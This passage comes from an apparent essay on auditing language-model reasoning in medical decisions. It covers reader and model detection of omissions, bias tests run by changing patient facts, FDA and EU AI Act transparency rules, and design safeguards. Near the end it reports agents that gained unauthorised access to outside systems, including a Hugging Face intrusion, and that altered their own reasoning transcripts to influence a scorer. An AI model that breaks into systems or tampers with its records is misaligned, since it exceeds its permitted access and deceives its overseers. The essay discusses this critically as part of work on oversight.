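Omissions were by far the hardest fault to see. A contradiction or an invented detail is on the page, but to notice an omission the reader has to think of the missing step herself. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to write down. A clinician could make the same mistake with consent by assuming someone must have asked the patient.

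These rates make a reader's flags hard to use. Suppose one chain in five has an omission and the rest are sound. The share of flagged chains that are truly faulty is:

(0.2 × 0.394) / (0.2 × 0.394 + 0.8 × 0.155) ≈ 39%

So about three in five flags would be false alarms. The absence of a flag would be little reassurance, because about 15% of unflagged chains would still have an omission, compared with 20% of all chains.

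Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who missed a planted fault trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound argument. These results don't prove that agreeing made people careless, since noticing a fault could also have made them disagree.

The verdicts give a better clue, because the researchers set them. Half of the arguments reached the verdict in the benchmark that supplied the situations, and half reached the opposite one:

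| | Sound arguments flagged | Omissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matched the benchmark | 4% | 31% |
| Verdict opposed the benchmark | 27% | 48% |

People flagged more arguments, including sound ones, when the verdict was one most people would reject. If one chain in five has an omission, about 66% of flags would be right when the verdict matches most people's views, but only 31% when it opposes them. Each figure in the table comes from roughly 100 people, so these shares are very approximate. Still, they suggest that a doctor who agrees with withholding intensive care could easily miss that nobody asked the patient, while one who disagrees might object to a sound chain.

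People also reported errors less often when an argument sounded confident. They reported an error in 40.5% of confident arguments, compared with 50.4% of arguments hedged with words such as "might" and "perhaps". These averages seem to include the sound arguments, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms, though the effect looked strongest for omissions. Tone hardly changed how much people trusted the system.

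The study has clear limits as evidence about hospitals. The readers were online workers, not clinicians, and each judged only one item about a social situation. A nurse or doctor who discusses consent every day might notice much more often when it is missing. On the other hand, the workers were explicitly asked about errors and had no patients waiting.

### Models as checkers of omissions

Six AI models that Park and colleagues tested as checkers had the same weakness. They caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A further test with three different prompts showed that the instructions made a big difference. The last column of this table shows the result of the earlier calculation for each checker.

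| Checker | Omissions caught | Sound arguments flagged | Flags that are right if one chain in five has an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 16% | 39% |
| Model asked whether there is any error | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| Model given definitions of the three faults | 79% | 20% | 50% |
| Model told to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 31% |

Defining the faults helped a lot without adding false alarms. Telling the model to look specifically for missing premises helped it catch a few more omissions, but also made it flag half of the sound arguments. Almost any argument leaves something out, so a checker has to distinguish the gaps that matter from those that don't.

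Omissions were also the most common fault when the researchers examined arguments that models had written without any planted errors, though this ranking of the faults is more believable than the rates. They reported omissions in 56% to 68% of the arguments they examined, but they probably meant 56% to 68% of the faulty ones, because a separate check found faults of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's arguments. Even 23% may be too high, since a model labelled the arguments and the same instructions had produced false alarms on 20% of sound ones.

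### Grading moral reasoning

A grader could mark omissions in a chain by checking it against a list of what good reasoning should include. *MoReBench* (2025) provides such lists for 1,000 moral dilemmas, some of them medical. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria and weighted each from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (an essential point). A model then judges which criteria a chain meets.

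The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning whatever conclusion it reaches. To test this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This is encouraging for medical audits because it suggests that two doctors who disagree about intensive care could still agree on whether a chain had considered the right things. Even the expert arguments scored well below the maximum of 1, so it is normal for people to miss some criteria too.

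Across 14 models, the chains met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations against each other. (These averages are from the paper's results table and match the individual scores; the paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) A chain can meet some criteria just by not containing something bad, which may make avoiding harm look easier than weighing considerations. For closed models, the researchers mostly had only summaries of the chains, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score of 26.9% for weighing could reflect what the summaries left out.

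Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark underrates models. They had models write the criteria for a dilemma, as the philosophers had. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the human lists, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered 68% to 72%. On this evidence, a model that never mentions a patient's wishes in its answer may still list them when asked what matters. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

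The coverage test may be too easy, however. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the points on the human lists, almost as many as GPT-5.4 (88%). A long list of standard considerations would probably match most human lists without much understanding of the case. Whether the model understood the case or only listed standard considerations matters less to an auditor, because a patient gains nothing from a consideration that the model could have listed but didn't use.

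The medical benchmark *PrinciplismQA* (2025) tests knowledge of the four principles with 2,182 multiple-choice questions and the ability to apply them to clinical dilemmas with 1,466 open-ended ones. Autonomy is relevant to 61% of the open-ended questions, so a model that habitually leaves out the patient's wishes should do badly on them.

### Changing one fact about the patient

A counterfactual test can reveal an assumption that the chain doesn't state. The auditor changes one fact about the patient, such as age, sex or a disability, keeps the rest the same and compares the model's answers. Suppose adding "deaf since birth" to the woman's chart made the model stop recommending intensive care. Deafness has no effect on whether her lungs recover. If this happened reliably, the model would be treating deafness as a reason to withhold care, even if both chains discussed only her lungs and mobility.

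Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai ran this test on a large scale. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further tests for those with a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

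*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on emergency triage, using 9,346 pairs of cases based on real hospital visits. The patient's gender and first name differed within each pair. The five models gave the two versions different urgency levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this rate in four of the five models and made all five agree less with the urgency levels that hospital staff had assigned.

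A changed answer doesn't always come from the changed fact, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran identical cases repeatedly and found that one model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They call this rate the instability floor, and show how it relates to the share of answers that change in a counterfactual test:

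expected share of changed answers = average floor + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends intensive care for a younger patient 60% of the time and for an otherwise identical older one 50% of the time. The average floor, the rate at which two runs on the same patient disagree, is 49%. The 10-point difference between the patients adds only 0.1², or 1 point, so answers would change in 50% of pairs. An auditor who only counted changes would almost certainly miss the effect. She would do better to count the changes in each direction, since in 100 pairs about 30 would favour the younger patient and 20 the older one.

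Direction also matters when interpreting the triage results. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate of changed answers, 43.8%, but the changes disadvantaged women and men almost equally often, so much of that rate may come from instability. DeepSeek-V3.1 put the woman in the less urgent category about twice as often as the man, which is much better evidence of bias.

The same test can compare chains as well as answers. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the patient's pronouns, measured how similar GPT-4.1's reasoning stayed, and found that it shifted in some cases. Comparing chains this way could show an auditor where to look, although two nearly identical chains can still differ in one crucial sentence.

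### When a different answer is justified

A model should sometimes give different patients different answers. In one case from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), changing a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg rightly changes the dose of heparin, another blood thinner. Sex can also change the right dose. If the invented patient's creatinine were 1.3, the standard formula would put her clearance at 26 and an otherwise identical man's at 31, so he should get 40 mg of enoxaparin and she should get 30 mg. Xu and colleagues, who swapped age and sex in their perturbation audit, therefore treat a changed answer only as a reason to look further.

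Auditors can deal with part of this objection before the test. Young and Matthews left out cases tied to one sex, such as pregnancy. Bellibatlu and colleagues specify in advance which differences are clinically defensible for each combination of patient characteristic and decision, and plan to have an independent clinician set a range of acceptable actions for each case. They haven't yet used these ranges to measure bias. Specifying the defensible differences first is a good safeguard because people can easily think of a medical reason for almost any difference after seeing it.

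But the list is only as reliable as the medical beliefs behind it. One study found that half of a sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people, and that those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A list written by those trainees might have justified the bias that the test was meant to find.

Age is the hardest case, because older patients are on average less likely to survive intensive care. An auditor could give both versions of the patient the same illnesses, the same frailty and the same estimated chance of survival. If the model still favoured the younger one, age itself would be affecting its decision. Some people would defend this preference when beds are scarce, since a younger patient has more years to gain. The test can establish that the model assumes age matters in itself, but the auditor needs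 a standard from outside the test to call that assumption flawed.

Counterfactual tests also can't detect an assumption that a model applies to everyone. A later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), tested 24 configurations of 17 models on written pain cases. None of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, although the results for opioids were less precise than those for pain ratings. Yet the share of responses that gave the same white male reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Differences in software and prompts may explain some of that range, but at least some of these configurations must be weighing pain relief against the risks of opioids very differently. Each could treat patients alike regardless of race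 or sex and still give all of them too little or too much pain relief.

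## What the law requires to be visible

A hospital can run a counterfactual test on any model it can query, but it can read the model's raw reasoning chain only if the vendor allows it. The law could require vendors to give access, but so far it mostly doesn't. None of the main American and European rules on medical AI mentions raw chains, and most of them would accept a displayed explanation. Two of them contain wording that an unfaithful explanation would arguably breach, but neither provides a way to check whether an explanation is faithful.

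### The American exemption

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of it through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

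1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace her judgment.
4. Its purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

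Software that fails any of these conditions is a device. The enoxaparin tool could plausibly pass the first three. The FDA's examples of exempt software include software whose recommendations on a prescription drug match the drug's approved label. Recommending a single specific dose would normally count as a directive and fail the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate.

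The agency issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. It did so without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but the guidance hardly mentions AI, except as one of several methods a product might use. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may meet the conditions in another way.

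### What counts as the basis

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by telling the clinician what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts for each patient, including any missing or unexpected values. Much of this information describes the product in general, and the maker can print it in the labelling. The FDA expects plain-language information about the underlying sources even when the software is complex or proprietary.

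A vendor could probably do all this without showing the chain. For the invented patient, one line would cover most of the patient-specific part: "weight 80 kg, creatinine 1.6, clearance 34, label threshold 30, dose 40 mg". A pharmacist could check that line against the chart much faster than she could read a raw chain. A summary such as "kidney function adequate, standard dose" would probably fail, because it leaves out the inputs. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the most relevant details first, so several thousand words of raw reasoning might count against a product.

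In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs. It still fails the fourth condition because the clinician can't tell which information from the record it considered, lacks details about the training data such as patients' breast density and ethnicity, and learns nothing about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

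In the other example, software ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs but fails because the clinician can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match her patient. A language model that answers from its training would have trouble here too, because it may not have relied on the studies it cites.

The phrase about key variables effectively requires explanations to be faithful. If a model gives 30 mg to every woman over 80 but the software gives kidney function as the reason for each dose, the software fails the test on a strict reading. But the FDA describes no method for detecting this, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong in the display. The agency says some developers may need usability testing, which could show whether clinicians understand the stated reasons but not whether those reasons determined the dose.

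The fourth condition also depends on what the software is meant to enable. It doesn't require evidence that clinicians reject bad recommendations when they see the basis for them, and the experiments with radiologists and other doctors give little reason to assume they do. The exemption therefore gives vendors a reason to display an explanation, and leaves the clinician responsible for catching any errors in it.

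If a product fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but its vendor doesn't have to reveal anything to the clinician. Regulation may be better for patients than an exemption, since a regulator can ask how often the doses are right.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA does not think that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if the software shows it. The agency also says that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

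The FDA hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this has been unclear since the 2022 version of the guidance, which dealt with urgency under the third condition. The FDA's examples help a little. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is a device. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. A decision about a once-daily preventive injection looks more like the fluids example.

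The advice about intensive care is harder to classify. The model gives it in advance, when there is time to think and to ask the woman what she wants. But a doctor might first read it at three in the morning, when the woman is struggling to breathe.

Software that advises patients directly falls outside the exemption however well it explains itself, because the third condition covers only advice to professionals.

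### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. One consists of AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I. It includes medical devices that need a third-party assessment before sale. The other, in Annex III, is a list of uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Four articles of the Act bear most directly on what people can see:

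| Article | Who gets to see | What they see | When | Would a displayed explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The maker and the hospital | An automatic record of events | Throughout the system's life | No, but a log without the chain might be |
| 13, transparency | The hospital | Enough to interpret the output, plus instructions for use | From delivery onwards | Probably |
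| 14, human oversight | The person supervising the system | Enough to interpret the output, guard against automation bias and override it | During use | Probably |
| 86, explanation | The person affected, on request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Afterwards | Yes, if it is accurate |

The first three apply to medical devices that count as high-risk. The current transparency standard, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Article 13*, is that hospitals must be able "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is hard to read as a right to the raw reasoning chain, because a pharmacist can interpret "40 mg, because clearance is 34" without seeing how the model got there.

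Logging looks more promising for an auditor, because a log is recorded at the time rather than written to explain a decision to a reader. But the Act requires a record of events and doesn't specify that a model's reasoning counts as an event, so an entry such as "06:00, recommended enoxaparin 40 mg" might comply. Makers and hospitals must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital could meet that duty by storing the vendor's encrypted blocks, even if it couldn't read them.

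Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives patients a right of their own, and it covers only the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the organisation that used the AI. A man whom a triage system sent home could ask the hospital why. The woman on enoxaparin could do so only if her dosing software also fell under one of the listed uses. The hospital must provide the explanation, but it may have received only a summary from the vendor.

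The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right to an explanation of AI decisions. It argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people effectively challenge the decision. By that standard, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because a patient would spend her effort disputing a reason that had no effect on the decision.

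### What a software maker can demand from a model vendor

The company that sells the ward's software often doesn't own the model inside it. Article 25 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with it. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article's wording as of July 2026, when a reform took effect that also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

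A maker could use this to ask the vendor for raw reasoning chains, but only if it needs them to comply. The vendor can refuse if a log of events and a displayed explanation are enough to satisfy Articles 12 to 14.

A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a dosing tool may be in a weaker position. It can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original company must then help it with documents and access for testing, unless that company clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into one.

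### Later dates and possible exceptions

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus reform, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other Annex I products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties. The reform removed machinery from this regime, but medical devices remain in it, as the law firm Reed Smith confirms in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

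Even in August 2028, the new duties won't apply to many tools. A maker that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market by then can keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't settle whether replacing the language model inside a dosing tool with a newer one is a significant change. An auditor should treat it as one, since a new model can reason differently and write down less of its reasoning.

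The European Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. A new provision allows it to limit several of them, including those on logging, transparency and oversight, for products already covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Medical devices are candidates because they have their own detailed safety rules.

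Article 86, which provides the right to an explanation, has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the postponed chapter. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in that chapter. A hospital could argue that the right does not apply to any system until December 2027.

The reform also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and retain relevant data, which comes closer to what an auditor needs. This power mainly covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. Specialised regulators remain responsible for some sectors. National authorities would oversee a dosing tool that a small company builds on another firm's model.

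### A phone contract and a credit score

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's highest court interpreted this right on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as poor. She asked how the assessment worked. An Austrian court found that the firm had told her too little, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to do in practice. The Court of Justice answered that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and how.

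The court did not require the firm to hand over its algorithm, and held that an algorithm alone would not be a clear enough explanation. A 30-page raw chain would probably not be clear enough either. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For the woman in hospital, this might be "at 50 kg the software would have recommended 30 mg". The hospital could find that out by running the model again with the correct weight, without reading the chain.

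The most important words here are "actually applied", which rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. A firm with a conventional scoring formula can comply by describing it, but a firm that uses a language model has no such formula. It can offer the model's reasoning chain, but experiments have shown that these chains can leave out what decided the answer, so the firm could honestly give a wrong explanation.

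Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its calculation logic and exact data sources were trade secrets. It relied on an Austrian law that generally denied access when an answer would endanger such a secret, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* recounts. The court held that a country can't make this a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person gets.

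This would suit raw chains well, because a judge can read one in private without exposing it to the copying that vendors worry about. She could compare the chain with the explanation the patient received and see whether the explanation had failed to mention the wrong weight, but she would still not know whether the chain itself was faithful.

The ruling is less certain to apply on a hospital ward, where a clinician signs the order. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's guide *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A patient's lawyer could argue the same about a recommendation that doctors nearly always accept, citing research on automation bias. But the SCHUFA case concerned contracts, and a clinician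 who checks the weight and recalculates the clearance has clearly made the decision herself.

### Holding someone responsible

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and conclude that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise.

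Their examples involve agents that broke rules, but the concern also applies to ordinary mistakes. At least four parties could be responsible for the 40 mg dose. The hospital may have left an old weight in the chart, the software maker may have sent the model the wrong field, the model may have misread the right one, and the clinician signed the order. A record of the inputs together with the reasoning chain would make it much easier to tell these possibilities apart. Without that record, only the signature is certain, and the clinician could easily be blamed although she could see less of the system than the companies that built it.

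The best objection is that the law has never needed access to people's reasoning to hold them responsible. A court can't read a surgeon's mind, and the surgeon's account after an operation goes wrong may be mistaken or self-serving, so the court asks what a competent surgeon would have done. In a product case, it can often decide whether the product was defective without asking what its makers were thinking. A dose of 40 mg for a woman whose clearance is 21 departs from the label, and her lawyer can prove that with simple arithmetic. If the vendor had to pay for such errors, it would also have a strong reason to find their causes, and it already has the reasoning chains.

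This objection is convincing for the dose, but less so for the recommendation against intensive care, because competent doctors might recommend the same for a frail woman of 82. The recommendation would be wrong if the model made it for a bad reason, such as giving less weight to the survival of anyone over 80. A lawyer can question a doctor about her reasons under oath, and she risks her licence if she lies, but neither applies to a model. Liability for outcomes also depends on somebody noticing the harm, and when a sick woman of 82 bleeds, her family may never suspect the dose.

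### A stored chain as evidence

Suppose the family does suspect it. The woman bled badly after four days on 40 mg, and the hospital has the raw reasoning chain, which includes "weight 80 kg".

The chain is most useful for showing what people could have known. Anyone who compared it with the chart could have found the error on the first day, whether or not the weight determined the dose. If the hospital's safety team had access to the log, a court might reasonably ask why nobody checked it. That gives hospitals a reason not to keep chains, which is an argument for a clear legal duty to store them.

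The chain is weaker evidence of what caused the dose. The model might have picked 40 mg because it is the usual dose, then written a calculation to fit. An investigator could test this by running the same model many times with each weight. If it nearly always recommends 30 mg at 50 kg and 40 mg at 80 kg, the weight very probably caused the error. If it often recommends 40 mg at both weights, something else caused the error.

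A clean chain proves least of all. Suppose a misleading referral letter may have led a model to the wrong diagnosis, and the chain doesn't mention the letter. Before reading it, an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the letter was to blame. In the experiment with wrong hints by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time. If the same holds here, and the model would never mention a letter that had not influenced it, the chance after reading the chain is:

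(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

So the vendor's lawyer could fairly say that the chain helps her client, but not by much. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini were never found to mention the hint. For a model like that, the chance would stay at 50% and the chain would be no evidence either way. (The experiment tested short displayed explanations, so the rates for raw chains may differ.)

An inquiry in 2026 had to rely on this kind of evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the inquiry, describes their main evidence as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with the agents' message board. The agents had believed that a scorer would read the transcripts and had looked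 for ways to alter them. METR found that they had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

A dosing tool is much less likely to tamper with its records, and a hospital can guard against tampering cheaply by storing logs where the model can't write to them. Henry thinks the deeper problem is that investigators had only what the agents wrote, and he would like investigators to examine the model's internal computation too. He concedes that the tools for this are immature, citing a 2025 post in which Google DeepMind researchers said that most current methods do poorly on large models and long chains of thought. A court could not yet put much trust in such tools.

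The investigators also couldn't query the main model, a research model that OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. A hospital could easily face the same problem, because vendors retire old models and a lawsuit may begin years after the injection. If the model is gone by then, the family's expert can read "weight 80 kg" in the stored chain but can't run the test that would show whether that figure changed the dose.

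## Ways to expose bad reasoning before it causes harm

A stored chain can help a family find out why the woman bled, but only after the harm is done. Several proposals are meant to prevent such harm. Some change how developers train or build a model, one tests the finished system before a hospital uses it, and others add a check between the recommendation and the patient. None of them repairs all five premises of the argument for reading chains.

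| When it acts | Proposal | Premise it mainly helps | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chains with fixed sections and a confidence score | Somebody can check the steps | Small models, mostly on mathematics |
| Design | Separate stages that pass on written evidence | Somebody can check the steps | 30 real eye cases |
| Design | Explicit rules that a separate program applies | The chain reflects what drove the answer | Proposed only |
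| Before release | Perturbation audit | The chain reflects what drove the answer | Separate parts, in experiments |
| Before action | A cue to be careful | The reader notices the fault | One trial with 72 physicians |
| Before action | Physician sign-off | There is time to act | 60 simulated consultations |
| Before action | Short decision record | The reader notices the fault | Not tested |

### Training models to write clearer chains

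In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to divide their reasoning into sections. Each model restates the problem, lists the facts it will use, writes a plan, works through it and answers. It then assesses its own work and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10. In the enoxaparin case, "weight 80 kg" would appear in the short list of facts near the top, where a pharmacist or a program could compare it with the chart.

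The models first imitated about 8,000 worked mathematics solutions in this format. Reinforcement learning then gave equal weight to a right answer, the correct order of sections, references back to earlier sections, and honest confidence. The reward for confidence was:

1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence divided by 10, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 0.19 at a confidence of 9 and 0.91 at a confidence of 3, so a model that is wrong scores higher if it admitted doubt.

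Sun and colleagues compared these models with others given the same amount of training but no sections, and rewarded only for right answers. They report gains of 44.0% in interpretability, 18.8% in faithfulness and 42.4% in reliability. The gain in interpretability depends on who judges it. An AI judge from the same family as the trained models strongly preferred the structured chains. When people compared chains from the largest models, they preferred the structured one 52.4% of the time and the plain one 46.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But readers with a strong preference favoured the structured chain, by 26% to 10%.

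To test faithfulness, the researchers added a line in which a professor gave the correct answer, then looked at problems that the model got right only with this hint. The largest structured model acknowledged the hint in 86% to 97% of these cases, depending on the test, compared with 66% to 89% for its plain counterpart. This is a real improvement, but the hint was always right, so the experiment did not test the more dangerous case of misleading information, such as a misleading referral letter.

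Another test measured whether the early sections affect the answer. The researchers took problems that the model had solved, multiplied every number in its restatement, fact list and plan by a factor of 2 to 5, and had it continue. The smallest model then got 27% to 50% of these problems wrong, but the largest got only 4% to 19% wrong. Larger models often started with the false numbers, then reread the question and noticed the mismatch. This could help a patient, because a model that lists the wrong weight might recover the right one from the chart. But for the same reason, a clinician who corrects the list of facts can't assume she has corrected the answer.

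The confidence scores are less useful than the headline suggests. On school-level mathematics, the largest model's average confidence was 9.9 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong, and a score of 8.6 is high enough that few nurses would stop an injection because of it. On questions about common sense, science and computer code, confidence matched accuracy less closely in the two larger structured models than in the plain models, in cases where the plain models gave a score.

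The method also lowered accuracy somewhat on hard problems. On three sets of competition mathematics, the largest structured model solved 57%, 34% and 38%, compared with 68%, 40% and 42% for its plain counterpart. Nobody has measured the loss in medicine. If it were anything like the eleven points lost on the first set, a hospital would be right to refuse the method.

### Tying claims to scans and guidelines

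In *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making*, Zhuang, Fang and colleagues (2025) present ReasonAgent, a system for eye disease. GPT-4o describes the patient's scans, and a search tool retrieves relevant passages from a textbook and recent guidelines. DeepSeek-R1 receives the description, the passages and the patient's history, and writes a diagnosis and a treatment plan with citations.

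R1 receives only GPT-4o's description of the scans, not the scans themselves, so a doctor who reads the description has seen all the image evidence that could have influenced the diagnosis. That is a stronger guarantee than a single model's account of which image evidence it used. It doesn't cover what happens inside R1, which could rely on something it learned in training and then cite a guideline that agrees.

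The researchers tested ReasonAgent on 30 real cases from a hospital in Shenzhen. Seven senior doctors rated answers from ReasonAgent, GPT-4o alone and three trainee eye doctors on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who had written which. The diagnoses were about equally good. ReasonAgent's treatment plans were better overall, but for the 27 common cases they didn't differ significantly from GPT-4o's, averaging 4.12 against 3.96. The advantage over GPT-4o was much larger for the three rare diseases, where 38% of the ratings for ReasonAgent's plans were 1 or 2, compared with 81% for GPT-4o's, but this result comes from only three patients. ReasonAgent also used a different reasoning model from GPT-4o and had access to guidelines, so we can't tell from this comparison what the separate stages contributed.

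The doctors rated the diagnoses and plans but not the reasoning steps. Zhuang and colleagues say that clinicians can trace a recommendation back to its evidence. This is plausible, but they did not test whether clinicians who do so catch more errors.

Errors in GPT-4o's descriptions of scans can carry over into R1's reasoning. In one case, GPT-4o failed to notice a membrane on the retina, and R1 reasoned as though it were not there. In another, GPT-4o described the retina as detached in one scan and attached in a second, and R1 resolved the conflict correctly. Anyone reading the descriptions can see that they conflict, but a doctor would find the missed membrane only by going back to the scan.

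Privacy is another problem, because the test used outside companies' services. A hospital that wanted to keep its data on site would have to run every component itself, including a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that this would strain its infrastructure.

### Rules that a clinician can inspect

*Critique of impure reason*, a review in the journal eLife, proposes two designs that take the final decision away from the language model. In one, software turns clinical notes into standard tables, and decision trees follow a series of branches to a prediction. In the other, a language model extracts diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines. A program called a symbolic solver then applies them to the patient's data as explicit if-then rules and prints the ones it used.

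For the woman on enoxaparin, the rules might be "if clearance is below 30, give 30 mg" and "otherwise, give 40 mg". A pharmacist could approve them once, for all patients. The solver's printout would accurately show how it reached the dose, because it can only use these rules. If somebody had added "if age is over 80, put comfort before survival", that rule would be in the same list, and an ethics committee could remove it.

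The review only proposes these designs, and their likely weak point is data entry, because a person or a program still has to copy the patient's weight into the solver. If a language model does this and wrongly enters 80 kg, the solver will apply a correct rule to the wrong number. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues used code to do the calculations, most of the extraction errors remained.

Rules are also a poor fit for many decisions. The review acknowledges that tree-based methods may do worse in ambiguous cases, which are common in clinics, and that standard tables can lose detail. Some of the methods it suggests, such as random forests, combine the results of many trees, so a clinician could not simply follow one branch to the answer. The rules for a preventive dose fit on a card, but nobody has managed to fit the rules for admission to intensive care on one. A hospital that tried might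 get a list that was easy to inspect but wrong for many patients.

The second design would also show clinicians the language model's chain of thought next to the solver's printout. A hospital using this design should label the two clearly, because only the printout is sure to show how the system reached its conclusion.

### A release test on the hospital's own cases

Whatever the design, a hospital can test how the system behaves before using it on patients. A perturbation audit changes one thing in a case and compares the new recommendation with what should have happened. Researchers have tried most of the necessary edits separately. A hospital could combine them in a protocol like this one, in which the examples and limits are illustrations:

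| What the hospital edits | Example | What should happen | What stops release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact | Change the weight from 80 kg to 50 kg | The dose falls from 40 mg to 30 mg | Any dangerous failure in 299 cases |
| An irrelevant fact | Add "deaf since birth" | The advice stays the same | Changes that favour one group more than chance explains |
| A misleading cue | Add a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis | The model resists it, or at least mentions it | No mention in over 10% of the cases where it changed the diagnosis |
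| A gap or conflict in the record | Include two different weights | The model points out the problem | A silent choice in over 5% of cases |
| The chain itself | Replace 50 kg with 80 kg partway through | The dose follows, or the model corrects the error | Neither happens in over 10% of cases |

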